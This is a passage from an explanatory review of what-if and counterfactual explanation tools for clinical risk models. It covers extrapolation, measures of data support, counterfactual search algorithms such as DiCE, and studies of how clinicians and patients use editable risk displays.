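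The proof excludes models whose predictions jump, such as decision trees. A tree sorts patients by rules like "systolic pressure above 160" and predicts from the development patients who satisfied the same rules. *General OOD detection via model-aware and subspace-aware variable priority* (Lu and Ishwaran, 2026) describes each set of rules as a box in the space of possible inputs. The outermost boxes extend outward without limit. If the highest cut for systolic pressure is at 160, patients at 165, 200 and 400 get the same prediction, provided their other values match. A random forest averages trees, so its predictions also level off.

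A tree-based model's predictions stay constant beyond the range of its training data, which prevents extreme predictions but can hide a dangerous change. The model can also give an unusual patient the risk of a different group. Suppose a tree groups together all patients with systolic pressure above 160, regardless of diastolic pressure. A patient at 165/60 then gets the average risk of people whose diastolic pressures were mostly near 100.

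Many neural networks compute a function made of straight-line pieces joined together. Beyond the data, the outermost piece continues, which usually pushes the predicted probability towards 0% or 100%. *Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023) showed this for two common types of network, using artificial data with two inputs. Both became more confident as the inputs moved away from the data. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, became more confident in some directions and less confident in others.

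A displayed risk of "11%" looks the same whether the data contain thousands of similar patients or none. Lu and Ishwaran warn that a risk score may look routine even for a patient with few similar cases in the data. A confidence interval helps only a little. It usually widens for patients far from the data, but its calculation assumes that the model has the right form. King and Zeng plot a curved model that is indistinguishable from a straight line within the range of the data. Beyond that range, the curve lies far outside the line's confidence interval.

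Good overall accuracy does not show that a model's predictions for edited patients are reliable, because developers measure accuracy on real patients. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026) compared classification models with similar accuracy and found large differences in how much a case's inputs had to change before its prediction changed. The differences depended on how close the case was to the boundary between two classes and how much data lay nearby.

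### Measuring how well the data support an edit

King and Zeng's test for extrapolation uses the convex hull, which is the smallest region that contains all the data and has no dents. With one input, the hull runs from the lowest value to the highest. With two, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points on a graph. The test counts a prediction as interpolation if the case lies inside the hull and as extrapolation if it lies outside.

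Drawing the hull is impractical with many inputs. For 1,000 patients and ten inputs, the hull could have on the order of 10^15 faces. King and Zeng instead check whether some weighted average of the real records, with no negative weights, equals the edited record. A computer can do this in seconds.

They tried the test on a common question in political science: what would happen if democracies became autocracies, or the reverse? Their data described countries by six characteristics, including infant mortality and openness to trade. They changed the type of government in 5,814 records, each covering one country in one year, and left the other characteristics alone, much as a what-if tool does. Only 28.4% of the edited records were inside the hull, including 53% of those that changed democracies to autocracies and 18% of those that changed autocracies to full democracies.

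These percentages don't carry over to medicine, where many edits are smaller. But they show how often changing one characteristic can put a record outside the range of the data, even when there are only six characteristics. King and Zeng suggest changing related characteristics together where possible, because that is closer to what happens in the world.

The hull has weaknesses of its own:

- It can contain empty regions. If a model's data came only from newborns and adults, a nine-year-old could be inside the hull although the model had never seen a child.
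- One mistyped record can stretch it.
- With many inputs it excludes real patients. If 1,000 patients have 100 unrelated measurements each, the next patient has an 18% chance of setting a new high or low on at least one of them. The hull would reject many more because of their combinations of values.

Measuring an edited patient's distance from real patients can show whether the edit falls in a region with no data. King and Zeng use a measure based on Gower's distance, which divides the difference on each input by that input's range and averages the results. Suppose the ages in the data span 50 years and the blood pressures span 100 mm Hg. If two patients differ by 10 years and 20 mm Hg, and only one of them smokes, the distance between them is (0.2 + 0.2 + 1)/3, or 0.47. King and Zeng then calculate the share of records whose distance from the edited patient is less than roughly the average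 distance between all pairs of records.

Additional inputs can hide a problem here too. Changing only the smoking field moves a patient by 0.33 in a model with three inputs but by 0.05 in a model with twenty. The Mahalanobis distance has a similar weakness. The 99% cut-off for D² rises from 9.2 with two inputs to about 76 with 50. A patient at 160/60 has a D² of 26.7 from blood pressure alone, which is over the two-input cut-off. If the other 48 inputs are unrelated to blood pressure and add a typical total of 48, the patient's D² is 74.7, which passes.

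The choice of distance measure can also change which of two patient groups a model applies to more widely. *ImmunoResponse Predictor*, a tool that predicts whether a cancer will respond to immunotherapy, reports the share of each patient group to which its model applies. By one distance measure, the share was 76% in a group with kidney cancer and below 60% in a group called UNC-108. By another, the shares were 60% and 73%, respectively.

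Density estimates measure how common each combination of values is. *Convex Density Constraints for Computing Plausible Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) uses a density threshold to define which edits are plausible, and some of the search algorithms in the next section build on this idea. A related method trains an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each record and then reconstructs it. The reconstruction error tends to be larger for records unlike the training data. *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* used this error to measure how far each patient was from a particular hospital's data.

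Reliable density estimates require a lot of data when there are many inputs. The threshold is also a matter of judgement, because raising it rejects more strange combinations but also more people with rare diseases.

An isolation forest picks an input at random, cuts the data at a random value, and repeats this until each record is alone. Unusual records need fewer cuts, so the method can identify them without estimating density directly. It is fast, but each cut uses only one input, which makes it less suited to detecting odd combinations of ordinary values. It also works on small samples of the data, often 256 records. A type of patient who makes up one in 1,000 records would be missing from about 77% of such samples, so might look like an error.

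Lu and Ishwaran compared many of these methods on 61 data sets, most of them not about patients. When they distorted the values of individual inputs within the observed range, isolation forests and several density and distance methods did best. When they disturbed the relationships between inputs, which is closer to what a one-field edit does, isolation forests were no longer among the best.

Lu and Ishwaran's own method came first in that test. It uses a random forest to find the inputs that matter for the prediction, and compares each new case with similar cases on those inputs only, so irrelevant inputs are less likely to hide an odd combination. However, they altered only such important inputs in the test, which favours a method that concentrates on them.

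All these measures describe how unusual a patient is, but they don't distinguish rare patients from impossible ones, so a tool would still need medical rules to identify the impossible ones. In *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, a later reply to critics, King and Zeng argue that measures based on the data are a much better choice unless researchers are certain of the model's exact form.

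### Ordinary patients and untried treatments

A patient can be entirely ordinary while the proposed treatment is one that similar patients never received. This breaks the positivity condition, under which patients with characteristics x must have a chance above zero of receiving option a:

P(A = a | X = x) > 0

A tool built on the hospital-only pneumonia data from an earlier section would be extrapolating if it estimated a patient's risk if treated at home, even when the patient's age, blood pressure and other inputs were all similar to those in the data. If the model has no input for the place of treatment, a patient at home can have the same record as one in hospital, so no measure of distance or density can detect the problem.

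When treatment is an input, these measures can still fail to distinguish two situations. Suppose a data set of 100,000 people includes 10,000 patients like Anna and 20 like Ben, and ten patients in each group received a certain drug. If the user edits either patient to be on the drug, ten real records match the result, so a density estimate would give both edits the same support. But only one in 1,000 patients like Anna received the drug, perhaps for an exceptional reason that the records omit. For patients like Ben, the numbers are small, but doctors clearly used both options.

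A tool can check whether an edited patient stays within the range of real patients by looking at treatment within groups of similar patients. *Clinical outcome prediction under hypothetical interventions* (2022) accepts a what-if question only if the new value is common enough in the patient's group, with a cut-off that can vary by task. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) describes an interface that shows how often similar patients received the treatment the clinician has selected.

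The same idea can identify mistakes in ordinary care. *Conditional Outlier Detection for Clinical Alerting* (Hauskrecht, Valko and colleagues, 2026) searched the records of 4,486 heart surgery patients for treatment decisions that were unusual given the patient's condition. The more unusual a decision was, the more likely a panel of experts was to judge that it merited an alert. But an unusual decision can be right, so rarity alone does not show that a proposed treatment is unsuitable.

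Deciding which patients count as similar is difficult. Ten yes-or-no characteristics divide 10,000 patients into 1,024 possible groups, averaging about ten people each. Twenty characteristics create more than a million possible groups, most of them empty. Using fewer characteristics makes the groups larger but may leave out a confounder. King and Zeng treat confounding and extrapolation as two of four separate sources of bias, and reducing one can increase another. The other two are adjusting for consequences of the treatment and adjusting incorrectly within the range of the data.

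Positivity also requires that some people in the data made the change being simulated, and a record made at one moment may not show any changes. A data set may contain many people with a BMI of 40 and many with a BMI of 25, but nobody who went from one to the other. A patient whose BMI is edited from 40 to 25 then resembles people who were always lighter. Lin and colleagues could study quitting because some of the New Zealand smokers had quit between visits.

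### Tests on altered patient records

Few studies appear to have counted how often users' edits in clinical tools fall outside the development data. The closest evidence comes from intensive care records that researchers altered to test whether software would detect the changes.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues used two American databases, with 54,826 and 18,180 patients after exclusions. They multiplied one input by 10, 100 or 1,000 and repeated the test with 100 different inputs. For the larger database, the table shows the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen altered record as more unusual than a randomly chosen real one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

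| Method | Input × 10 | Input × 100 | Input × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local outlier factor (compares density around a record with density around its neighbours) | 84.4% | 89.4% | 90.5% |
| Uncertainty of a standard neural network | 40.5% | 27.1% | 14.2% |
| Uncertainty of a transformer | 50.9% | 55.8% | 71.3% |

The standard network became more confident as the input became less realistic. At a factor of 1,000, it was more confident about the altered record in about 86% of comparisons. A tool that used this network's confidence to detect bad edits would tend to miss the worst ones.

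Local outlier factor did much better but still missed some changes that a doctor would notice at once. This may be partly because multiplying a value near zero hardly changes it, so some altered records may have remained ordinary. Most edits in a what-if tool are far smaller than a tenfold change, so they should be harder to detect.

Subtler differences between real patients were even harder to detect. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues used only people over 70 as the reference data, the best method scored 57% at recognising younger patients as different. They note that the groups may overlap a lot, since many 65-year-olds have similar measurements to 75-year-olds.

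Ulmer and colleagues had found the same misplaced confidence three years earlier. Most of their models predicted death well, with C statistics between 0.82 and 0.85, but gave more confident predictions as the researchers multiplied an input by up to 10,000. The models also failed to flag as unfamiliar most of the patient groups left out of the training data, although they did flag newborns.

Carefully edited patient records can look realistic. In *Improving Rare Medication Recommendation with Counterfactual Data Augmentation and Large Language Models* (2026), a licensed expert and several language models examined 50 original patient records and 50 that an algorithm had edited, and could not consistently tell which were which. However, a record can look convincing even when there are few real patients similar to it.

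These studies measure whether software or people notice a strange record, not how wrong the prediction is. An impossible patient has no correct risk to compare the prediction with, but for a rare but possible patient, researchers can test the model on real patients who differ from its development data. *ImmunoResponse Predictor* did this with four groups. Accuracy was 69% to 86% in the three groups that its preferred distance measure rated as better supported, and 53% in the fourth, UNC-108.

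Four groups are too few to establish a pattern, and the developers recommended that distance measure after seeing that it matched the results. Accuracy is also a poor guide when most patients have the same outcome. The model was right for 83% of the kidney cancer group, but predicting "no response" for everyone would have been right for 86%.

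## Scenarios generated by algorithms

Some algorithms search for small changes to a patient's values that would produce a target prediction. The changed values are called a counterfactual explanation. These algorithms can reach unrealistic combinations of values more easily than a user with a slider, because they accept any combination that gives the target prediction and is close to the original values. Many of them build on an objective from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), a paper about explaining automated decisions to the people they affect.

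### The search objective

The algorithm leaves the model alone and looks for the edited patient x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

x is the patient's real record, f(x′) is the model's prediction for the edited patient, and y′ is the target. The squared term penalizes missing the target, and λ sets how much that penalty counts. The distance d divides the change in each input by that input's median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of how much patients typically differ from the median, and adds up the results.

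In this invented example, a patient has an 18% risk, a systolic pressure of 160 mm Hg and a total-to-HDL cholesterol ratio of 6.0. The target risk is 15%, and the algorithm may change only the pressure and the ratio. The hazard ratios are 1.14 per 20 mm Hg and 1.19 per unit of the cholesterol ratio, as in earlier sections, and the MADs are 10 mm Hg and 0.8.

Suppose the search starts from the patient's own values. Lowering the ratio by one MAD would reduce the risk by 2.1 percentage points, while lowering the pressure by one MAD would reduce it by only 1.0. Both changes add the same distance, so the algorithm edits the ratio. It stops when any further change would add more distance than it saves in penalty. If the risk is still too far from the target, it increases λ and searches again. With risk measured in percentage points, the results are:

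| λ | Cholesterol ratio | Systolic pressure | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6.00 | 160 | 18.0% |
| 0.1 | 5.74 | 160 | 17.3% |
| 1 | 4.96 | 160 | 15.3% |
| 10 | 4.86 | 160 | 15.0% |

At the lowest λ, the penalty for missing the target is so small that the best solution leaves every input unchanged. Blood pressure does not change at any λ, because this distance favours large changes to a few inputs. A distance that squared the changes would spread them across more inputs, giving a ratio of about 5.1 and a blood pressure of about 154.

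The distance depends on how much patients vary, and that variation is a poor guide to how hard a change is to make. If the MAD of the cholesterol ratio were 0.3 instead of 0.8, the algorithm's scenario would leave the ratio at 6.0 and lower the patient's blood pressure by about 30 mm Hg.

For a neural network, the software calculates how the objective responds to a small change in each input, then moves all the values slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this many times from several random starting points, because a search can get stuck at a solution that is better than those nearby but not the best overall. The output of a decision tree changes in jumps as inputs are edited, so some tools instead generate many random edited versions of the patient and keep those that reach the target.

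*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* applies the objective to a network that predicts diabetes in women of Pima heritage from eight inputs. The search targeted a risk score of 0.5 and kept every input within the range of the training data. One woman would have had a score of 0.51 if her insulin level two hours into a glucose test had been 154.3. Another would have needed particular values of both glucose and insulin. Neither result includes a way to reach those values.

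The method treats the inputs as independent. The paper argues that this is reasonable for people checking their records for errors, since a mistake in one field need not affect the others. It acknowledges that doctors choosing an intervention might need an accurate causal model, which is much harder to build.

### What developers add to the search

Developers can exclude inputs such as age and sex from the search, and limit the others to a permitted range. The widely used DiCE software, which Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019) introduced in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, has both options. It also produces several scenarios at once, because a patient who cannot exercise may still be able to take a tablet. For k scenarios c1 to ck, it minimises

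(1/k) Σ loss(f(ci), y) + (λ1/k) Σ d(ci, x) − λ2 det(K)

The loss is zero once a prediction is safely past the threshold, so moving it further does not reduce the loss. The last term favours scenarios that differ from each other. In it, det(K) is the determinant of K, a table whose entry for each pair of scenarios is 1/(1 + d), where d is the distance between them. With two scenarios, the determinant is 1 − 1/(1 + d)², which is 0 for identical scenarios, 0.75 for scenarios one unit apart and 0.94 for scenarios three units apart. After the search, DiCE undoes small changes to continuous inputs as long as the prediction stays on the desired side of the threshold.

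Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on data about income, loans, credit and bail. Nearly all the scenarios changed the prediction as requested, but some scenarios for raising predicted income involved getting married, probably because married people in the data earned more. They warn that the method uses no causal knowledge of the inputs and could suggest that someone obtain a higher degree while becoming younger. To address this, they suggest discarding scenarios that break known causal rules. *Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023) stresses that DiCE and similar methods work on the trained model. Asking for more scenarios therefore gives more ways to change the prediction, all subject to the same confounding.

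*FACE* (2019) describes an algorithm that searches real records. It links each person to similar people and looks for the shortest path from the patient to someone with the desired prediction. Steps through regions with few records count as longer. Users can forbid particular steps, such as from smoker to never-smoker, and can set a minimum density of similar records around the endpoint and a minimum confidence in its prediction.

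*Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) multiplies the length of each part of a path by the negative logarithm of that part's likelihood. Suppose a direct path has length 3 and crosses a region where the likelihood is 0.05, while a detour has length 4 and stays where the likelihood is 0.4. The weighted length is 9.0 for the direct path and 3.7 for the detour, so the algorithm selects the detour.

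FACE assumes that a scenario is actionable if such a path exists. But each point on the path is a different person, so the path does not show that any of them made the change. *Longitudinal Counterfactuals* (2024) proposes judging plausibility with longitudinal data, which follow the same people over time.

Another approach uses a generative model, which learns to produce records like those in its training data. With an autoencoder, for example, the search can vary the compressed version of the record instead of the inputs, so values that usually occur together tend to change together. Learned patterns can also limit which conditions a tool adds to a record. *Clinical outcome prediction under hypothetical interventions* gives the example of heart failure, which is rarely a plausible addition for a young patient.

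Developers can also try to make the scenarios more plausible by changing how they train the prediction model. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) does this by using generated scenarios during training. The method reduced a measure of implausibility by about 10% on three non-clinical data sets but had no significant effect on two others.

Causal rules can reject bad scenarios, and they can also update other inputs when one changes. With rules like those of Sperrin and colleagues, an algorithm that lowered BMI would also lower blood pressure and cholesterol before calculating the risk. The estimated benefit would still be wrong if the risk model's coefficients were not causal.

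| Addition | Plausibility | Actionability | Causal truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fields | No | Rules out changes to age or sex | No |
| Permitted ranges | For each value separately | Only if the ranges reflect what treatment can achieve | No |
| Diversity | No | Improves the chance that one scenario is achievable | No |
| Paths through real data | Yes, if the records are accurate | Assumed, except for steps that users forbid | No |
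| Generative models | Usually, for common kinds of patient | No | No |
| Causal rules | Keeps linked values consistent | Rules out some impossible changes | Only if the rules and the risk model are both correct |

### When a valid result is no use

Researchers call a scenario valid if it changes the prediction as requested. In *Stacked Ensemble Model With Explainable AI for Early Detection of Heart Disease*, Nahar, Siam and colleagues (2026) asked for changes that would move a low-risk patient into the high-risk class. One of the three scenarios raised the patient's age by 0.4 standard deviations, or almost four years. This scenario is valid, and it confirms that age can affect the model's prediction, but a doctor cannot act on it because no one can stop the patient from getting older.

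Another scenario raised the patient's maximum heart rate to 3.07 standard deviations above average. That is about 218 beats per minute, based on the average and standard deviation that Nahar and colleagues report, while the highest value in their data is 202. When they asked how a high-risk patient could become low-risk, all three scenarios changed the patient's sex. They acknowledge that some of these changes are not actionable and recommend using the scenarios to audit the model. Holding age and sex constant and limiting heart rate to the observed range would have prevented all of these changes.

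Such limits still allow edits in the wrong direction. In *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*, Alalawi (2026) used DiCE with age and sex fixed and every blood test kept within 3.5 standard deviations of the average. The data covered 615 people, only 75 of whom had hepatitis, fibrosis or cirrhosis. To move a patient with cirrhosis (severe scarring of the liver) into the healthy class, DiCE raised albumin by 2.5 standard deviations and bilirubin by 2.2. Higher albumin is consistent with a recovering liver, but higher bilirubin usually means the liver is clearing waste less well. To move what was probably the same patient from cirrhosis to hepatitis, DiCE raised AST and GGT, two enzymes that typically fall as the liver recovers.

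The range limits were also very wide. If a test's results followed a normal distribution, limits of 3.5 standard deviations either side of the mean would exclude only about one person in 2,000. The limits applied to the final value rather than the size of the change, so an edit could move a patient by up to seven standard deviations. Because Alalawi could not fix the random seed, repeated searches gave different answers. In a separate run for the cirrhosis patient, none of the four scenarios noticeably changed albumin or bilirubin.

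Alalawi cautions that the scenarios are neither recovery pathways nor treatment recommendations. Even changing albumin and bilirubin in the right direction would not treat hepatitis C, because they mostly reflect the state of the liver. Doctors treat the disease with antiviral drugs.

Limiting the search to treatments avoids that problem. *Acute myocardial infarction prognosis prediction with reliable and interpretable artificial intelligence system* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2024) describes RIAS, a tool that takes this approach. RIAS predicts death after a heart attack, using data from a Korean registry. The clinician selects the inputs that DiCE may change, such as drugs prescribed at discharge, and sets limits on the doses.

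Kim and colleagues' first example is a 62-year-old man with a weakened heart, very low haemoglobin and signs of kidney damage, who went home without a beta-blocker or a statin. RIAS predicted a 95% risk of death within 12 months. When the clinician allowed changes to beta-blockers, RIAS proposed 4.59 mg of bisoprolol, and the predicted risk fell to 38%. They say the tool "accurately anticipated" the drug's effect, citing trials and guidelines that support beta-blockers for patients with weakened hearts.

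The trials support the direction of the change, but a 60% relative reduction from one drug is implausibly large. About 74% of patients in the registry received beta-blockers, and doctors may have withheld the drugs from some patients too ill to tolerate them. The model could then treat a missing prescription as a sign of severe illness, which is confounding by indication in the opposite direction from the blood pressure examples.

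The discharge drugs are also a problem, because the model uses them to predict death in hospital, and patients who die in hospital never receive a discharge prescription. The registry's death rates were 3% in hospital and 6% at 12 months. If the 12-month figure includes the hospital deaths, as it seems to, about half the patients who died within a year had no chance to receive a discharge prescription. A missing prescription would then predict death partly because some patients had died before they could be given one.

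The second example is a 69-year-old man who had major bleeding and kidney injury after his heart attack. Adding clopidogrel, which prevents clots, left his predicted risk at 95%. The drug might still make a difference, because RIAS calibrates its output by sorting predictions into bins and giving everyone in a bin the same risk, which would hide any change within a bin. The display also doesn't estimate his risk of further bleeding, which is important for this patient.

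### Diabetes targets and clinicians' ratings

Few developers have asked clinicians what they think of generated scenarios. Lenatti, Carlevaro and colleagues (2022) did so in *A novel method to derive personalized minimum viable recommendations for type 2 diabetes prevention*. They used Canadian primary care records from 2,791 people who later developed type 2 diabetes and 2,791 who did not. The ten inputs included fasting blood sugar, BMI, systolic pressure and several blood fats.

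Their classifier draws one boundary around the high-risk patients and another around the low-risk patients. It makes no decision about patients who fall outside both regions or in the overlap between them. The algorithm places 10,000 points throughout the low-risk region and selects the one closest to the patient. Age and sex stay fixed, and a patient with hypertension keeps the diagnosis.

The closest point tends to lie just inside the boundary, where a small rise in blood sugar could return the patient to high risk. Lenatti and colleagues therefore also tried shrinking the low-risk region until it contained fewer than 8% of the high-risk patients in the training data. For a 63-year-old woman with a fasting blood sugar of 6.2 mmol/L and a systolic pressure of 133 mm Hg, the original region gave targets of 5.3 and 124, and the smaller one gave 4.5 and 114.

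Even the "minimum" changes could be demanding. With the smaller region, the median change for women with hypertension included a 5.3-point fall in BMI, or about 14 kg for a woman 1.65 m tall.

Seven clinicians rated scenarios from the smaller region. The table shows two of the patients.

| | Woman, 63: now | Target | Man, 55: now | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fasting blood sugar (mmol/L) | 6.2 | 4.5 | 5.8 | 5.0 |
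| BMI | 28.7 | 25 | 44.1 | 40 |
| Systolic pressure (mm Hg) | 133 | 114 | 157 | 134 |
| LDL cholesterol (mmol/L) | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| HDL cholesterol (mmol/L) | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Triglycerides (mmol/L) | 1.5 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Total cholesterol (mmol/L) | 4.9 | 3.8 | 5.9 | 6.2 |
| Clinicians who agreed with the targets | 7 of 7 | | 4 of 7 | |

The clinicians who disagreed about the man thought his BMI needed to fall further. Nobody seems to have objected to the woman's HDL target, although it moves her further below the recommended level. The man's total cholesterol rises while its main components stay the same or fall, which is hard to explain biologically. None of the seven clinicians listed total cholesterol among the measurements that mattered to their ratings, and only two listed HDL. Four described the scenarios as realistic overall.

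Agreement among seven clinicians, only one of them an endocrinologist, is weak evidence that the targets would prevent diabetes. The same survey showed how hard it is to judge diabetes risk from these inputs. Four of the seven rated an 84-year-old woman's risk as minor, but she developed diabetes within a year. Three rated a 56-year-old man's risk as moderate, and he did not develop diabetes.

The technical scores can't replace the clinicians' assessment. Every scenario was valid according to the classifier, but that classifier correctly classified only 59% of patients in the test data. The algorithm found a scenario for 99.6% of 734 high-risk patients, compared with 62% for DiCE. The 99.6% came from the original region. With the smaller region that the clinicians assessed, the algorithm found scenarios for 65% of a larger set of patients. DiCE also used a different classifier, which had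 already misclassified about 20% of the patients.

Clinicians can spot faults that validity scores miss. *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* (2025) describes an algorithm that edits normal electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, until a model classifies them as heart attacks. The researchers interviewed three practitioners with between three and more than 40 years of experience reading electrocardiograms. The practitioners were concerned when the algorithm changed signals from chest electrodes in a way that did not match the known location of the damage.

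### Patient timelines generated from an edited record

The methods described so far produce one edited record and one prediction. A timeline model instead generates what might happen next, including test results, prescriptions and discharge. *Generating Counterfactual Patient Timelines from Real-World Data* (Akagi, Seki and colleagues, 2026) describes one that works like a language model but predicts the next entry in a medical record rather than the next word. The software picks an entry at random according to the predicted probabilities, adds it to the record and repeats.

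Akagi and colleagues trained the model on records from more than 340,000 patients at the University of Tokyo Hospital up to the end of 2022. They then took 195 covid-19 admissions from 2023 and edited one value at a time:

- Age, by adding 5, 10 or 15 years.
- C-reactive protein (CRP), a marker of inflammation, by adding 50 to 200 mg/L.
- Creatinine, by adding 1, 3 or 5 mg/dL.

For each edited record, the software generated 256 versions of the following seven days. The estimated probability of an event is the share of versions that contain it, so if the patient died in 32 of them, the estimated risk of death would be 12.5%.

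Higher CRP led to more deaths and more use of the antiviral drug remdesivir, and the larger increases also led to longer stays. Higher creatinine led to more deaths but less remdesivir, which fits the advice at the time to use the drug cautiously in people with poor kidney function. Age had weaker effects. Deaths rose clearly only when the edit added 15 years, and remdesivir use and length of stay showed no consistent trend. Akagi and colleagues suggest this is because the patients were already old, with an average age above 65, and because infection-control rules kept even mild cases in hospital.

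The fall in remdesivir use shows that the model had learned how doctors behave as well as how the disease progresses. An edit can therefore change the later treatment that the model predicts, which a static risk formula cannot show. But the model learned these links from ordinary records, so they are associations. CRP predicts death partly because it reflects how ill a patient is, so lowering CRP in the record would not show the benefit of a drug that lowers it. The study tested only whether outcomes moved in the expected direction, since nobody can observe what would have happened to the patients if their values had been different.

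*Controllable Sequence Editing for Biological and Clinical Trajectories* (2025) describes a similar test of a model called CLEF, using two groups of people with type 1 diabetes. The researchers edited laboratory values to make each patient look healthier or sicker, and generated the next ten steps of the record. They compared the generated records with real ones from healthy people and from other patients with diabetes. This comparison tests whether the generated records resemble real ones, but not whether a treatment could move a patient from one kind of record to the other.

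Akagi and colleagues did not simulate different treatment choices, although they consider this a critical goal. They say this requires robust causal modelling and that researchers have no widely accepted way to evaluate the results. For example, adding remdesivir to a record would bring back confounding by indication, because doctors tended to give the drug to patients with more inflammation.

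## How clinicians and patients use what-if displays

The best evidence on what-if displays in real consultations comes from software much simpler than a timeline model. In the RICO study of risk communication, researchers filmed NHS Health Checks, which England offers to adults aged 40 to 74 to assess their risk of cardiovascular disease. Some practitioners used JBS3, the lifetime calculator with editable risk factors, and others used QRISK2, the predecessor of QRISK3.

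A what-if display can affect how well people understand a model, whether they rely on it only when it is right, how good their decisions are, and whether patients change their behaviour or become healthier. Improving one of these outcomes does not guarantee improving another. For example, a patient can understand a risk and still keep smoking, and a doctor can trust a model more without making better decisions.

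### Inside 173 health checks

*Quantitative examination of video-recorded NHS Health Checks* (Gidlow, Ellis and colleagues, 2020) reports what happened in the consultations. The team recruited 12 general practices in the West Midlands, paired them by local deprivation, and randomly assigned six to JBS3 and six to QRISK2. Nurses and healthcare assistants carried out the checks. The researchers briefly trained the JBS3 group and asked them to show each patient both a heart age and the age the patient could expect to reach without a heart attack or stroke, along with the effect of at least one change, such as giving up smoking.

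Two researchers then coded the recordings second by second.

| | JBS3 (100 checks) | QRISK2 (73 checks) |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 20.7 minutes | 19.2 minutes |
| Time spent discussing cardiovascular risk | 2.1 minutes | 1.3 minutes |
| Practitioner edited inputs to show a change in risk | 92% | 21.9% |
| Patient asked a question about risk | 32% | 12.3% |
| Ratio of practitioner's to patient's speaking time | 2.35 | 3.21 |

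The 92% mostly shows that practitioners did as the researchers had asked. The 21.9%, or about 16 checks, is a better guide to what they do unprompted. That figure might have been lower with QRISK2 alone, because two of the six practices had extra software that made editing easier.

Patients in the JBS3 group asked more questions, which may mean that they were more engaged, or that they were more confused because JBS3 gave them more numbers to ask about. The researchers cannot separate the effect of editing from the effects of heart age and the pictures, because JBS3 added all three at once.

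The difference in time spent discussing risk is also uncertain. Discussion of risk took up 10.2% of the average JBS3 check and 7.4% of the average QRISK2 check, with overlapping confidence intervals. The team had hoped to film 240 checks. Patients in the JBS3 group were six years older on average, which could have prompted more discussion of risk regardless of the software.

### What patients and practitioners understood

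The researchers later replayed parts of the recordings to 40 of the patients and asked how they had interpreted them. Gidlow, Ellis, Cowap and colleagues (2021), in *Cardiovascular disease risk communication in NHS Health Checks using QRISK®2 and JBS3*, found that many had not understood their ten-year risk. One woman correctly remembered her 6% risk but explained it as "1 in 6", which is almost three times as high. A 74-year-old man with a 25% risk thought the odds were "pretty good".

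The same man had also heard that he could expect to reach age 82.7 without a heart attack or stroke. He took this as a prediction of when he would die, and it upset him until someone cleared up the confusion. Patients found heart age easier to understand and remember, because they could compare it with their real age.

Most patients liked seeing the risk change on the screen. A 61-year-old woman called it "really clear and understandable". But she said of her own ten-year risk of 4.8%, "I don't know how you would lessen that." Her examples of edits were being much heavier and smoking, which both raise the risk. She had apparently learned that the number could change, but not how to lower hers.

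The 15 practitioners were enthusiastic about editing too. One told Gidlow and colleagues that patients moved closer to the screen and asked questions. Another called it "an eye-opener" for patients. But none of the practitioners had been trained to communicate risk, and six had no formal training in health checks. One said of the ten-year figure, "I don't feel that I understand … what the percentage is really." Several judged patients' understanding from reactions such as nodding, but admitted that this was unreliable.

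Some practitioners also chose unhelpful edits. They showed non-smokers with raised cholesterol how much their risk would increase if they started smoking, when the effect of lowering their cholesterol would have been more relevant. The software worked correctly, but these patients learned only the benefit of continuing not to smoke.

### Finding the control and noticing what it did

Bhattacharya, Stiglic and colleagues (2023), in *Directive Explanations for Monitoring the Risk of Diabetes Onset*, tested a dashboard that predicts diabetes from Slovenian primary care records. They asked 11 health professionals, most of whom had experience in direct patient care, whether the system could show what would happen if a patient's blood sugar were below 6 instead of 7.5. Six of the 11 did not answer correctly.

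The researchers blamed the prototype, a set of clickable screens on which the editing function was hard to find. The result therefore does not show whether the six could have interpreted the new risk. For a second study, with 45 health professionals and 51 people with diabetes, the team added icons to mark the parts that users could edit. Participants preferred displays that compared the patient's values with those of other patients, but this preference does not show that they read those displays correctly.

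After finding the what-if control, users still need to know whether the displayed risk is for the original patient or an edited version. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) compared a dashboard with a conversational assistant. Three participants suggested improvements to the dashboard, including reference ranges beside the inputs, a control to restore the patient's original values, and clearer feedback when an edit changes the prediction.

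These requests matter because confusing actual and projected risk can mislead a patient. The RICO team left seven recordings out of one analysis because the practitioner had told the patient a projected risk instead of the actual one. If the invented smoker with an 18% risk heard only the 10.4% calculated for a non-smoker, they might see little reason to quit.

### Using edits to test a model

The case for editing inputs is stronger when the goal is to check whether a model behaves sensibly. Suresh, Lewis and colleagues (2022) tested this use in *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs*. Eleven physicians and three medical students classified single heartbeats on an electrocardiogram as normal or as one of three abnormal types, with help from a model.

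Each participant used three displays, each with a set of 12 heartbeats. One highlighted the parts of the heartbeat that had most influenced the prediction. Another showed the most similar heartbeats in the training data, with their diagnoses. The third also showed similar heartbeats, and had an editor that let participants change the signal, for example by stretching it, and see whether the prediction changed. The model was wrong about four of the 12 heartbeats in each set. The table gives the share of predictions that participants accepted.

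| Model's prediction | Highlighted parts | Similar heartbeats | Similar heartbeats and editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 64% | 70% | 67% |
| Wrong | 73% | 48% | 50% |

Appropriate reliance means accepting correct predictions and rejecting wrong ones. With the highlighted display, participants accepted wrong predictions more often than correct ones. Seven of them leaned towards the right answer at first, then convinced themselves that the model's wrong answer was correct. Showing similar heartbeats made them more cautious, so they accepted about one fewer wrong prediction in every set of 12.

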